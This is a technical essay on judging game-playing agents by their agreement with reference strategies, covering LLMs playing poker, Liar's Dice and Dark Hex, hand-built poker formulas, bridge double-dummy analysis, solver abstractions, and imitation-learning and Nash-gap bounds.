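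Rerunning the same solver won't reveal this. *Preference-CFR* (2024) reports that CFR, which CFR+ is based on, reaches the same Kuhn equilibrium whatever strategy it starts from. The problem extends beyond Kuhn poker. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) shows that even the simplest two-player no-limit poker game has infinitely many equilibria. Where people supply the reference, the equivalent baseline is agreement with a second expert, which can be very low. Bai and colleagues cite a study in which spine surgeons who saw the same cases agreed on treatment with a kappa of only 0.04 to 0.13.

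### Three language models, five games

Kingston and colleagues' study shows how these choices and baselines work together. It tested Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Mistral-Nemo models, each with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel (a bidding game), Liar's Dice and Dark Hex (a board game with hidden moves). Each model played each game against four opponents: a program that always bets, an agent trained by self-play, the reference strategy, and a program designed to calculate the best response to its beliefs. Each of the 60 combinations had ten runs of 1,000 hands. CFR+ produced the reference strategy, which is almost unexploitable in all five games.

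After each action, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask the model what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards, dice or moves. They then checked whether the action was a best response to that belief. The chance level is how often a random legal action would pass this check. It varies slightly between models because they reach different situations.

| Game | Chance level | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
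|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Leduc poker | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Goofspiel | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Dark Hex | 0.50 | 0.35 | withheld | 0.24 |

Qwen's agreement of 0.44 in Liar's Dice is a much better result than OLMo's 0.52 in Kuhn poker, which is barely above chance. On average across all games, Qwen beat chance by 0.18 and Mistral by 0.08, while OLMo only matched it. OLMo scored above chance in Leduc poker but below it in Goofspiel and Liar's Dice.

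The chance level also shows how much a looser rule for ties inflates agreement. The main analysis counts two actions as tied only if their values differ by less than a millionth of a payoff unit. Widening that threshold to a hundredth raises Mistral's overall agreement from 0.46 to 0.58, but it also raises its chance level from 0.39 to 0.47, so most of the gain is due to chance.

How good the models' beliefs themselves look depends on the baseline. Against an equilibrium opponent, their average distance from the correct belief was 0.250 to 0.288. An agent that worked out the correct belief at its first decision and never updated it would do better than any of them, with a distance of 0.167 to 0.180. The models appear to have learned something when compared with an agent that treats every possibility as equally likely, whose distance would be about 0.35.

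The researchers also used scripted opening moves to put the models in positions that the reference almost never reaches. In Liar's Dice, Qwen's policy was 0.107 from the reference, a random player's was 0.557, and OLMo's was 0.860. A model can be further from the reference than random play partly because it always plays a single action where the reference mixes several.

Some models ignored the state of the game. In 14 of the 60 combinations, the model saw too little variety for the researchers to judge. In eight more, the reference's most likely action never varied among situations with the same legal options, so a model could match it without using any other information about the game. In 10 of the remaining 38, the reference's action varied among such situations but the model's never did. These 10 were all four of OLMo's combinations in Kuhn poker, all four of Mistral's in Leduc poker,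 one of OLMo's in Leduc poker and one of Qwen's in Goofspiel. A model that always picks the same action can still score well. In Kuhn poker, OLMo's action was within 0.01 payoff units of the best one in 83% of decisions, compared with 78% for Qwen and 80% for Mistral.

All these results come from temperature 0. When the researchers repeated the experiment at 0.2, the number of combinations in which the action never varied fell from 16 to 5, counting those where the reference didn't vary either. OLMo no longer always took the same action in Kuhn poker. The prompt also affected which models repeated a single action. With an earlier version, Mistral did so in Kuhn poker and OLMo didn't.

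In the study by Kingston and colleagues, two models changed order on the main measure of agreement between action and belief when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.2. Mistral's score fell from 0.431 to 0.402, while OLMo's rose from 0.390 to 0.434. The study concludes that its belief results held at the higher temperature, since the averages moved little. Its narrow confidence intervals don't account for such changes in order, because the ten runs at temperature 0 differ only in the deal.

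The researchers also withhold a belief score if fewer than 30 decisions are usable or if the model's answers don't fit the scoring format. They do the same if the model gave one action and one belief across situations where the correct belief differed, or if the run had no two situations to compare. They still print each withheld number, with the reason. At temperature 0 they withheld 57 of 180 scores, all in Goofspiel and Dark Hex. *Poker Arena*, by contrast, gives a model zero for bet sizing when the model has made too few bets to judge, so a reader can't tell missing data from bad play.

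The researchers advise withholding a score whenever the action never varies with the state. The rule is more lenient and removes a score for unresponsiveness only when the belief is also constant. OLMo's score of 0.52 in Kuhn poker therefore stayed in the results, although OLMo took the same action throughout.

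## Examining what the reference assumes

Even a well-chosen measure only shows how close an agent is to the reference. If the reference ignores something important, an agent that takes it into account will lose points for doing so. An evaluator should therefore audit the reference before scoring any agents, by writing down five things:

1. Inputs: what the reference knows about each situation.
2. Actions: which choices it can make.
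3. Opponents or surroundings: how it presumes everyone else behaves, and what it presumes about anything hidden.
4. Objective: what it maximises, if anything.
5. Its own result: how well it does on the real task, for example its winnings or its exploitability.

The evaluator then compares the first four entries with the real task. For each difference, it helps to find a situation where it changes the best action and to work out how much worse the reference's choice is there. The fifth entry matters because a reference can rest on crude assumptions and still perform well.

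### A poker reference built from a formula

Yi and Yi (2025), in *Beyond Game Theory Optimal*, compared four ways of training poker agents by their agreement with a hand-built reference. The reference's main input is *e*, the player's chance of winning the hand. Raising gets a weight proportional to max(0, 3(*e* − 0.55)) and folding gets max(0, 3(0.45 − *e*)). The reference then adjusts for the betting round and the type of board (such as whether the shared cards are all of one suit) and scales the probabilities of calling, raising and folding to add up to one. Before those adjustments, a player with a 70% chance of winning has a raising weight of 0.45 and never folds. Between 45% and 55%, both weights are zero and the player always calls.

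| Audit question | Yi and Yi's reference | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chance of winning, betting round, type of board | Size of the pot, price of calling, earlier bets |
| Actions | Call, raise, fold | Size of the raise |
| Opponents | Hands independent of one another | Shared cards, and what a bet reveals |
| Objective | None; the thresholds are set by hand | Chips won or lost |
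| Its own result | Not reported | Winnings and exploitability |

Omitting the price of a call is enough to make the reference wrong in some cases. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) gives the example of an opponent who bets $10 into a pot of $30. A call risks $10 to win $40, so it pays whenever the chance of winning is above one in five. If there is no further betting, a player with a 30% chance gains 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 10 = $5 on average by calling. The formula gives folding a weight of 0.45 here. It would give the same weight if the bet were $300, even though calling would then lose $111 on average.

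The formula also leaves out bluffing, which is betting or raising with a weak hand to make an opponent with a better hand fold. It sets the weight on raising to zero when the chance of winning is below 55%.

With *k* players, Yi and Yi replace *e* with *e*^(*k* − 1), the chance of beating all the opponents if each contest is independent. A hand that beats one opponent 70% of the time would then beat five opponents about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The formula gives raising such a hand zero weight and folding it a weight of 0.85.

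But the contests aren't independent, because the players share the same five cards, and a card that improves a player's hand against one opponent usually improves it against the rest. Before six players look at their cards, each has a one-in-six chance of winning, ignoring ties. The formula would give each of them 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Yi and Yi's test situations have the same problem. The average of *e*⁵ over the chances they generate for the first betting round is about 5%, so the six players' chances would add up to only 31%. The paper lists the independence assumption among its limitations and warns that it could make the scores less accurate.

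The test situations are also artificial in how they distribute the chance of winning. For the last betting round, Yi and Yi draw it from Beta(3,3), which peaks at 50% and gives 79% of hands a chance of winning between 25% and 75%. They describe this distribution as U-shaped and wanted it to make most hands near-certain winners or losers.

### What the agreement scores show

All four training methods use self-play. CFR is the method that CFR+ refines. MCCFR is a faster version of CFR that samples individual hands, DeepCFR replaces CFR's tables with neural networks, and NFSP trains one network to beat the current opponent and another to imitate the agent's own average play. The fifth agent gives each action a probability of one third. The table shows each agent's top-1 agreement with the reference.

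| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players | 6 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 0.600 | 0.478 | 0.272 | 0.239 | 0.242 |
| DeepCFR | 0.100 | 0.212 | 0.235 | 0.223 | 0.248 |
| MCCFR | 1.000 | 0.266 | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| NFSP | 0.520 | 0.288 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.095 |
| Random | 0.600 | 0.266 | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.021 |

With two players, the random agent ties with CFR. An agent that really picked one of three actions at random would match the reference about a third of the time, whatever the reference did, but the random agent's score ranges from 0.600 down to 0.021.

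Tie-breaking is a likely cause, though this is an inference, since the paper doesn't describe how it handles ties. When all three actions have the same probability, many programs take the first in the list. Yi and Yi's list begins with "call", so the random row probably shows the score of an agent that always calls. If so, the reference prefers calling in 60% of two-player situations but only 2% of six-player ones. That fits the formula, because raising *e* to the fifth power turns most hands into folds. By the same inference, an agent that always folded would match well over 90% of the six-player answers.

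DeepCFR's scores are also misleading. Its KL divergence and cross-entropy equal the random agent's to three decimal places at every table size, so its policy was probably almost uniform. Tiny differences in probability would then decide which action counted as its most probable. That could explain both its score of 0.100 with two players and its first place with six.

With three to six players, MCCFR has exactly the same top-1 agreement as random play. Its cross-entropy is worse (1.154 to 1.278, compared with 1.099 for random play), but its KL divergence, which Yi and Yi calculate in the opposite direction, is better. Yi and Yi still credit MCCFR with "the best or near-best accuracy" at these player counts.

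MCCFR's perfect score with two players is hard to interpret because the paper describes the reference in two incompatible ways. In one place, Yi and Yi give the formula and write that they did not use a full solver. In another, they call the reference a strategy computed by MCCFR over many iterations. The score therefore means either that MCCFR matched the formula, which isn't an equilibrium, or that a short run of MCCFR matched a longer one.

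If the reference gave zero probability to any action, as the printed formula does, the random agent's KL divergence would be infinite. Yi and Yi report 0.457, so their program must have given every action some probability, perhaps through the adjustments. That could have produced some raises with weak hands, but nothing in the paper ties their frequency to the size of the bet. The tables don't report exploitability or winnings, so readers can't tell from them whether the reference, or any agent that matched it, plays well.

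### What it costs never to bluff

A game with a single bet can show what a player loses by leaving out bluffs. It is much simpler than the poker Yi and Yi had in mind, and Ganzfried and Chiswick solve it as one case of a larger family. The pot contains one chip. The bettor holds either the best hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and can check or bet one chip. The caller's hand always ranks between those two. If the bettor checks, the stronger hand wins the pot.

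In equilibrium, the bettor always bets the best hand and bluffs with half of the worthless ones. The caller calls half the time. The best hand wins two chips when the caller calls and one when the caller folds, for an average of 1.5. A bluff loses one chip when the caller calls and wins one when the caller folds, for an average of zero. Overall, the bettor earns (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75 chips. The next table shows what happens against other callers.

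| | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor bluffs half the worthless hands | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bettor never bluffs | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

A bettor who never bluffs earns only 0.5 against a caller who always folds, so with a pot-sized bet, leaving out bluffs can cost a quarter of the pot per hand. For a bet of *b* times the pot, the cost is *b*/(2(1 + *b*)) of the pot, or a sixth for a half-pot bet and a third for a bet of twice the pot.

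If an evaluator uses the bettor who never bluffs as the reference, an agent that copies it has a total variation distance of zero. An agent that plays the equilibrium has a distance of 0.5 with worthless hands and zero with the best hand, for an average of 0.25. The score therefore ranks the exploitable agent above the one that plays the equilibrium.

Yi and Yi's formula does no better as the caller. Before the bet, the caller's hand has a 0.5 chance of beating the bettor's. The formula has no input for the bet, so *e* stays at 0.5 and the caller always calls. A bettor who never bluffs can then earn one chip per hand, a third more than in equilibrium.

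Hand-built rules can be tested. Many players use a rule of thumb from this kind of game, which is to call with probability pot/(pot + bet), or one half for a pot-sized bet. Ganzfried and Chiswick compared the rule with equilibrium solutions to 100,000 small games in which they varied how often each player had each hand. The rule's root-mean-square error was about 8 percentage points of calling frequency, mostly because it ignores that players should call less when the bettor's hands tend to be stronger. A rule that took this into account reduced the error to about 5 points. The comparison shows which assumption to fix, though it doesn't measure how many chips the errors lose.

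### Bridge with all the cards visible

A reference can also use information that the agent doesn't have. In bridge, two pairs of players compete to win tricks, rounds in which each player plays one card. One player, the declarer, tries to win a promised number of tricks, called the contract. The declarer plays their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table and are called the dummy. The other pair defends. The declarer and each defender can see their own hand and the dummy, but not the other two hands.

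Double-dummy analysis removes that uncertainty by calculating how many tricks each side would win if all four players knew where all 52 cards were and played perfectly (*Optimizing αμ*, 2021). This makes it a precise and convenient reference. Ginsberg (2011), in *GIB*, used it to compare the bridge program GIB with human players from top championships by counting how often a declarer's play turned a makeable contract into an unmakeable one.

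Ginsberg also explains what goes wrong when a program chooses its cards by this analysis. GIB dealt the hidden cards at random many times, solved each deal with every card visible, and picked the play with the best average result. Suppose a contract depends on a missing queen, which either defender is equally likely to hold, and the declarer has four possible plans:

| Plan | Real chance of success | Average double-dummy result |
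|---|---|---|
| A: assume the left-hand defender has the queen | 50% | 50% |
| B: assume the right-hand defender has it | 50% | 50% |
| C: postpone the guess | 50%, if the declarer learns nothing more | 100% |
| D: play so that the queen's position doesn't matter | 100% | 100% |

The analysis overrates plan C because it assumes the declarer will know where the queen is when the time comes to guess. As a result, GIB would choose between C and D at random, although D is clearly the best plan. This error, called strategy fusion, consists of letting the declarer play differently in situations that belong to the same information set. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives a hand where the analysis counts four spade tricks every time, although the declarer has to guess who holds the queen and will be right only about half the time.

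Double-dummy analysis therefore undervalues plays that combine several chances, like plan D, and gives no credit to plays that gather information. In Cazenave and Ventos's example, a good declarer would play the other suits first to learn how the defenders' spades are likely to be divided, but that is pointless if the declarer can already see the defenders' cards.

The reference also misses plays that exploit what the defenders don't know. Cazenave and Ventos describe a king that a program may throw away as useless, because a defender's ace would always capture it if everyone could see the cards. A real defender might not play the ace in time, and the king would then win a trick.

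These weaknesses showed up in GIB's results. Ginsberg tested it on 180 problem deals from a commercial training program. GIB made 100 of the contracts, compared with 33 for a rival program, and most of its failures came from not combining chances. Its score is still strong for a program with such an unrealistic assumption, and at a 1998 contest it finished twelfth in a field that included 34 of the world's best card players.

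Counting double-dummy errors can also assign an error to the wrong play. If a declarer neglects to gather information and then guesses wrong, the guess is counted as the error, although the real mistake came earlier. If the guess is right, no error is counted. Ginsberg acknowledges that the count slightly favours GIB, since humans get no credit for setting the defenders difficult problems. A double-dummy score also leaves out much of the skill of deducing what the hidden hands contain. According to *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024), professionals can usually find the best play when all the cards are visible, and the top players stand out by these deductions.

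The best argument for double-dummy analysis is that it predicts average results well. On his bridge website, Richard Pavlicek compared its predictions with the results of 79,942 contracts from major championships. Declarers won 9.28 tricks on average and the analysis predicted 9.21, so he concludes that work based on it should generally be sound. *Ted's Bridge World Simulatron* cites a similar gap of 0.1 tricks in nearly 400,000 online hands.

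However, the averages are close partly because errors cancel out. A defender who can see every card always makes the best opening lead, which real defenders often miss. When Pavlicek started the analysis after the defender's actual lead, the prediction rose to 9.44 tricks, more than declarers won. The gap also depends on the contract. In the lowest no-trump contract, declarers won 7.09 tricks, while the original analysis predicted 6.79. Double-dummy results are therefore reasonable for estimating tricks over many deals but much less reliable for judging a particular play.

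Training can introduce the same assumption. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) rewards agents for bidding to good contracts, using double-dummy results averaged over random deals of the opponents' cards. The averaging accounts for uncertainty about which opponent holds a missing queen, but the declarer still guesses correctly in every deal. Contracts that depend on such a guess will look better than they are.

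Newer methods remove part of the problem. Cazenave and Ventos's search makes the declarer choose one card for all the deals still possible, but it still assumes the defenders can see everything, so it can't identify a good deception. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays when the cards become visible, and reports the clearest gains in games where strategy fusion matters most.

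### The assumptions inside a solver

A poker solver bluffs and doesn't look at hidden cards, so it is a much better reference than either of these. But it usually solves a simplified game, and the evaluator needs to know how that game differs from the one the agent plays.

The first simplification is to allow only a few bet sizes. Suppose the bettor in the one-bet game can also bet twice the pot. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* shows that the bettor should then always bet two chips with the best hand, bluff two chips with two thirds of the worthless hands, and never bet one chip. This earns 0.83 chips per hand instead of 0.75. If the reference came from a solver that allowed only pot-sized bets, every two-chip bet would count as the wrong size and the bluffs would count as too frequent.

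A solver's answers can also be arbitrary after a bet that the bettor never makes in equilibrium. In the game with both sizes, the caller can call a one-chip bet with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and still be in equilibrium. As in Kuhn poker, an agent gets a lower agreement score if it plays a different equilibrium from the solver's.

Restricting bet sizes lowers profit by a similar amount when hands vary more widely. *Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) analyses a game in which each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1 and only one player can bet. With no limit on size, the equilibrium strategy uses every possible bet, with the strongest hands betting the most, and the bettor's average profit is 1/14 of the pot. If only pot-sized bets are allowed, solving the same game gives a profit of 1/18 of the pot, more than a fifth lower. Spears also found that raising the maximum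 bet can make some hands less profitable, because the caller adjusts. Changing the allowed bet sizes can therefore change both how much a hand is worth and how much it should bet.

The second simplification, a form of abstraction, is to group similar hands and use the same action probabilities for every hand in a group. Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, measured the effect in two Texas hold'em situations with one shared card still to come. They grouped hands by their average chance of winning, solved the smaller game, and calculated the resulting strategy's exploitability in the full game. With 20 groups, exploitability was 3.4% of the pot in one situation and 10.9% in the other. With 100 groups, it fell to 1.0% and 2.6%.

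The chance of winning is a poor basis for grouping hands because it doesn't show why a hand might win. A mediocre hand that is already complete may win as often as one that needs a particular card to become very strong, but a player should often bet them differently. Some hands are also useful for bluffing because they contain a card that an opponent would need for a strong hand. When Li and Huang sorted hands into 50 groups by how much their strength could change as well as their average strength, exploitability fell from 1.9% to 0.5% of the pot in the first situation and from 5.9% to 2.5% in the second. An agent that distinguishes hands the solver merged will get a lower agreement score, even when the distinction is correct.

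The third assumption is about which hands each player could have. Ganzfried and Chiswick note that users of PioSolver, a popular program, have to supply these themselves. Their own small games show that this choice can reverse the correct play. With cards numbered 1 to 10, all equally likely for both players, the first player's equilibrium strategy is to check a 10 as a trap. If the first player instead always has a 1 or a 10 and the second player has a middling card, the equilibrium strategy is to bet the 10 every time. A benchmark may not state which hands its reference assumes.

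Finally, a solver assumes equilibrium play on both sides, so its strategy doesn't adapt to opponents who play badly. In the one-bet game, a caller who knows that the bettor never bluffs should always fold. The equilibrium caller calls half the time and loses a quarter of a chip more per hand against this bettor than a caller who always folds, yet the caller who folds would score lower on agreement with the equilibrium.

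*Poker Arena* shows several of these assumptions in one benchmark. It scores language models' bet sizes and use of table position against published solver results, which it treats as indicative rather than as ground truth. That caution is justified because seven models play at the same table, and with more than two players an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee any particular result. The minimum bet also rises tenfold over each 20-hand session, so the starting stack of $1,000 falls from 100 big blinds to 10, and a solver result for one depth may be wrong for another. The opponents also didn't play much like equilibrium players. The most cautious model chose to play 14.8% of its hands and the loosest 32.0%.

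## What close agreement guarantees

An agent that agrees with a carefully audited reference in 99% of recorded situations can still do worse than the reference. How much worse it can do depends on how many decisions the task involves and whether an opponent can exploit the agent's mistakes.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has one agent and no opponent, lasts *T* steps, and gives between zero and one point per step. For simplicity, suppose also that neither policy randomises. The evaluator runs the reference policy and checks, at each state the reference reaches, whether the agent would have taken the same action. Let *e* be the share of steps where the agent would have acted differently.

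1. Over a run of *T* steps, the expected number of disagreements is *Te*.
2. The chance of at least one disagreement can't be larger than the expected number, so it is at most *Te*.
3. Until the first disagreement, the agent does exactly what the reference would do and earns the same points.
4. After it, the agent may be in a state that the reference never visits, where the score is no guide to its behaviour. At worst it earns nothing more, which costs at most *T* points.
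5. The expected loss is therefore at most *Te* × *T* = *T*²*e*.

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this order in 2010. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) credits them with also showing that the bound can't be improved in general, even for tasks with only three states.

With *e* = 1% and *T* = 100, an agent whose errors are independent has a 63% chance of departing from the reference at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The bound on its loss is 100² × 0.01 = 100 points, which is all the points available, so the bound guarantees nothing. On a ten-step task, an agent with the same 1% disagreement rate can lose at most one point out of ten. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points over 100 steps would require a disagreement rate of 0.1% or less.

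The actual loss depends on where the errors fall. If they are independent and the agent earns nothing from its first error onwards, it loses about 37 of the 100 points. But an agent that always gets the first step wrong, and agrees with the reference in the other 99 states, also scores 99% and could lose all 100 points. A third agent that gets every step wrong from one starting position in a hundred, and copies the reference from the rest, scores 99% too but loses at most one point on average.

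The last two agents differ in the share of runs with at least one disagreement, which is 100% for the one that always gets the first step wrong and 1% for the other. Foster and colleagues show that the expected loss is at most this share times the range of the total reward. An evaluator with complete recorded runs can easily calculate the share and report it beside the usual agreement rate.

### Asking the reference about the agent's own states

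The *T*²*e* bound is so weak because it accounts for disagreement only in states that the reference reaches. DAgger, an algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects the missing information. It runs the agent, records the action the reference would take in each state the agent reaches, adds these records to the training data, and repeats.

Measuring disagreement on the states the agent itself visits gives a better bound. Let *u* be the most the agent can lose from one wrong action if the reference takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent acts differently from the reference with average probability *e* per step, it loses at most *euT* on average over *T* steps. For example, if *u* is 2 points, an agent with a 1% disagreement rate loses at most 2 points on average over 100 steps.

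How much this helps depends on the task. A software agent that opens the wrong menu can close it again, so *u* is small. If it deletes the only copy of a file, even the reference can't recover. When a single action can ruin a whole run, *u* equals *T* and the bound is *T*²*e* again. The method also needs a reference that can be queried in new situations. A solver can be, but a medical record only contains what the clinician did for actual patients.

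Foster and colleagues then showed that agents can often learn from recorded runs alone far better than the older analysis suggested. They studied behavioural cloning that minimises cross-entropy. Suppose the reference never randomises and training chooses among *M* candidate policies, one of which matches the reference exactly. With *n* recorded runs and a total reward that varies by at most *R*, the agent's expected loss is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no more than

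8*R* ln(2*M*/*δ*)/*n*.

The number of steps doesn't appear in this formula. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 runs and *δ* = 5%, the loss is at most 1.4% of *R*, however long the runs are. If the agent can earn a point at every step, *R* equals *T*, and the number of runs needed for a given loss grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². This assumes that the same policy, such as a single neural network, handles every step. If each step needs its own learned policy, *M* grows with the length of the task, and the number of runs needed is again proportional to *T*².

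The proof works because minimising cross-entropy fits the probability of whole runs, which limits the chance that the agent departs from the reference anywhere in a run. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of querying the reference can improve on this result for every set of candidate policies. Querying can still help a great deal in some cases, such as when the reference's first move is hard to copy but a wrong first move is easy to correct.

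In the researchers' experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the agent's loss relative to its reference did not grow noticeably with the length of the run. The agent could match the reference because both had the same network design. The loss did grow in a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complicated policy.

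None of this makes a per-step agreement score more informative. An evaluator who knows only that an agent disagrees in 1% of recorded situations can still rely only on the *T*²*e* bound. The factor of *T* also returns if every candidate policy errs at some fixed rate, as when a small network is trained to copy a complicated solver. If the reference randomises, as poker solvers do, the number of runs may have to grow with *T*² even when the agent can query the reference.

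All these bounds compare the agent with the reference, and Foster and colleagues stress that they don't assume the reference is optimal. If the reference earns 60 of 100 possible points and a bound guarantees that the agent earns at most 2 points fewer, the agent is guaranteed only 58.

### Value gap and Nash gap

In a game with other players, an agent can match the reference's results and still be easy to beat, like agent A in Kuhn poker. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) distinguishes two measures for a group of agents that have each learned to copy one player in a reference equilibrium. The value gap is the most any player loses when everyone switches from the reference policies to the copies. The Nash gap is the most any player could gain by switching from its copy to a best response while the others keep their copies. The Nash gap can be large even when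 the value gap is zero.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a navigation app that learns to copy the route recommendations of an earlier version. If every driver obeys, recommending the same routes as the old app in the same traffic is enough. If drivers can ignore the app, its recommendations after someone takes another road also matter, and the old app's records may contain no such cases.

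They split a player's gain from deviating against the copies into three parts:

- what the same deviation would gain against the reference;
- how much better the deviating player does against the copies than it would against the reference;
- the value gap for that player.

If the reference is an equilibrium, the first part is never positive. Close imitation keeps the third part small. The second part depends on what the copies do in the states that the deviation leads to, and agreement in the states the reference usually visits doesn't limit that part.

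### A state the demonstrations never showed

Tang and colleagues construct a game in which this second part is as large as it can be, apart from two steps. Both players share the points in their game, but the idea is easier to see in a contest where the first player takes points from the second.

The game lasts 100 steps, and at each step both players choose action 1, 2 or 3 at the same time. If the first player opens with 2 and the second with 1, they move to a side state. Any other opening puts them on a main road, where neither player scores. In the side state, repeating the same pair of actions leads to a toll road, where the first player takes one point from the second at each of the remaining 98 steps. Any other pair leads to the main road.

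In the reference equilibrium, both players open with 1, and both would play 3 in the side state. The first player can't gain by opening with 2, because the second player would answer with 3 and they would return to the main road. The second player can't gain either, since it never wins points.

Suppose a copy learns from recordings of this equilibrium. In every recording, both players open with 1 and stay on the main road. The copy does the same, but in the side state, which never appears in the recordings, it happens to play 1.

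| | Second player's action at the start | Second player's action in the side state | First player's winnings from always playing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 98 |

The copy agrees with the reference in every recorded situation, and two copies playing each other would produce the same games as the reference, so the value gap is zero. But the Nash gap is 98 points. More recordings wouldn't help, because none of them would include the side state.

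Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, prove a stronger version for games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Every method that learns from a fixed set of recordings leaves a large Nash gap in at least one such game, even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of how actions lead from one state to the next. A learner that knows the rules still can't tell which action the reference would choose in a state it never visits.

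### How much coverage is enough

Bergerault and colleagues show that exact matching guarantees an equilibrium if the reference visits every state. Matching here means that the copies and the reference have identical state-action frequencies, so they reach each state and take each action there equally often. Dividing the frequency of an action in a state by the frequency of the state gives the probability of choosing that action, so the copies must be identical to the reference and the Nash gap is zero. If the reference never visits a state, both frequencies are zero and the ratio is undefined.

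They state their results for endless games in which a point *t* steps from now counts as *γ*^*t* points. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below one, and one point per step forever is worth 1/(1 − *γ*) points, or 100 when *γ* is 0.99. This total takes the place of the number of steps. When some states are never visited, even an exact match of state-action frequencies can leave a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − *γ*), as in the toll-road game.

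Matching only how often each state comes up guarantees even less. Bergerault and colleagues give an example with three states in which two players are penalised if they choose different actions. The reference players coordinate and earn an average of 2/3 of a point per step. The copies choose different actions every time and lose a point per step, yet both pairs visit each state a third of the time. Every state is covered, but the Nash gap is at least (5/3)/(1 − *γ*), or about 167 points when *γ* is 0.99.

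Visiting every state gives little protection if some visits are rare. Suppose the first player in the toll-road reference opens with 2 in one game out of 1,000, without lowering its payoff. The side state then accounts for one step in 100,000. A copy that always plays 1 there agrees with the reference 99.999% of the time, but an opponent who heads for the side state will trigger the error in every game.

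Freihaut and colleagues measure this danger with a concentrability coefficient, which is roughly the largest ratio of how often a state comes up when one player best-responds to a copy to how often it comes up in the reference's own play. For the side state, the ratio is 1,000. Their upper bound on the Nash gap of behavioural cloning is proportional to this coefficient and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, so four times as many recordings halve the bound. If the best response leads to a state that the reference never visits, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

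An evaluator usually can't calculate the coefficient from an agreement test, because the coefficient depends on the best responses to the agent. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that in general two-player games, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is in a class of problems that researchers believe have no efficient solution. An evaluator can still test a particular agent, which requires only a best response to that agent.

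### When the best response stays the same

A more encouraging result holds when each player's reference policy is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. The standard example is bidding exactly what the item is worth to you in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

In such a game, a player who wants to take advantage of imperfect copies can do no better than play the reference policy. The toll-road game is different, because the first player's best choice depends on what the second would do in the side state. With a dominant reference, Bergerault and colleagues prove that the Nash gap among *n* players is at most

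2*nε*/(1 − *γ*)².

Here *ε* is the largest average difference between any player's copy and its reference policy, measured on the reference's states. The difference is the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. A 1% disagreement rate between deterministic policies therefore gives *ε* = 0.02.

Since 1/(1 − *γ*) corresponds to the number of steps, the bound grows with the square of the task's length, as *T*²*e* does. For two players with *γ* = 0.9 and 1% disagreement, the bound is 8 points and the largest possible gap is 20. With *γ* = 0.99, the bound is 800 points, far above the maximum gap of 200. The bound guarantees a gap of at most one point in that longer game only if the copies disagree with the reference no more than about once in 80,000 decisions.

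Few competitive games have dominant strategies, so Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to games in which the best response changes only a little when the other players' policies change a little. They call this best-response continuity. If a difference of *ε* in the others' policies can shift a player's best response by at most *δ*(*ε*), the Nash gap is at most

(2*nε* + *δ*(*ε*))/(1 − *γ*)².

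With dominant strategies, *δ* is always zero. Rock-paper-scissors is close to the opposite extreme. If a copy of the even mixture throws rock 34% of the time and the other two 33% each, the best response is to throw paper every time, which is far from the even mixture. For a single round, the formula then guarantees only that the Nash gap is below about 1.4 points, although always throwing paper wins just 0.01 points on average. A large jump in the best response can therefore make the guarantee useless even when the copy is hard to exploit. The loss is small here because the game ends before the opponent can lead the copy into unfamiliar situations.

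Rewarding players for randomising can make best responses change more smoothly. Bergerault and colleagues tested this in a game of tag on a grid of six squares and found that larger rewards for randomness generally reduced *δ*. They caution that reducing *δ* lowers the bound but does not necessarily lower the actual Nash gap.

### Learning what to do after a deviation

If the reference can be queried, an agent can learn what to do in the states that an opponent might force on it. Tang and colleagues extend DAgger by querying the reference for its actions under every possible deviation, but the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. Freihaut and colleagues propose two more efficient methods. One repeatedly finds a best response to the current copy and queries the reference in the states that this response leads to. The other, MURMAIL, trains an opponent to reach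 the states where the copy and the reference differ most, without needing a best response. An evaluator could also use such an opponent to choose test situations.

These methods need many queries. Under Freihaut and colleagues' guarantees, halving the Nash gap takes 16 times as many queries with the first method and 256 times as many with MURMAIL. In their experiments, MURMAIL reduced the gap in a game where behavioural cloning failed completely, but cloning could be more efficient in games where the recordings covered the important states. For small games, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) gives a more efficient method that first learns how to reach each state and then copies the reference there.

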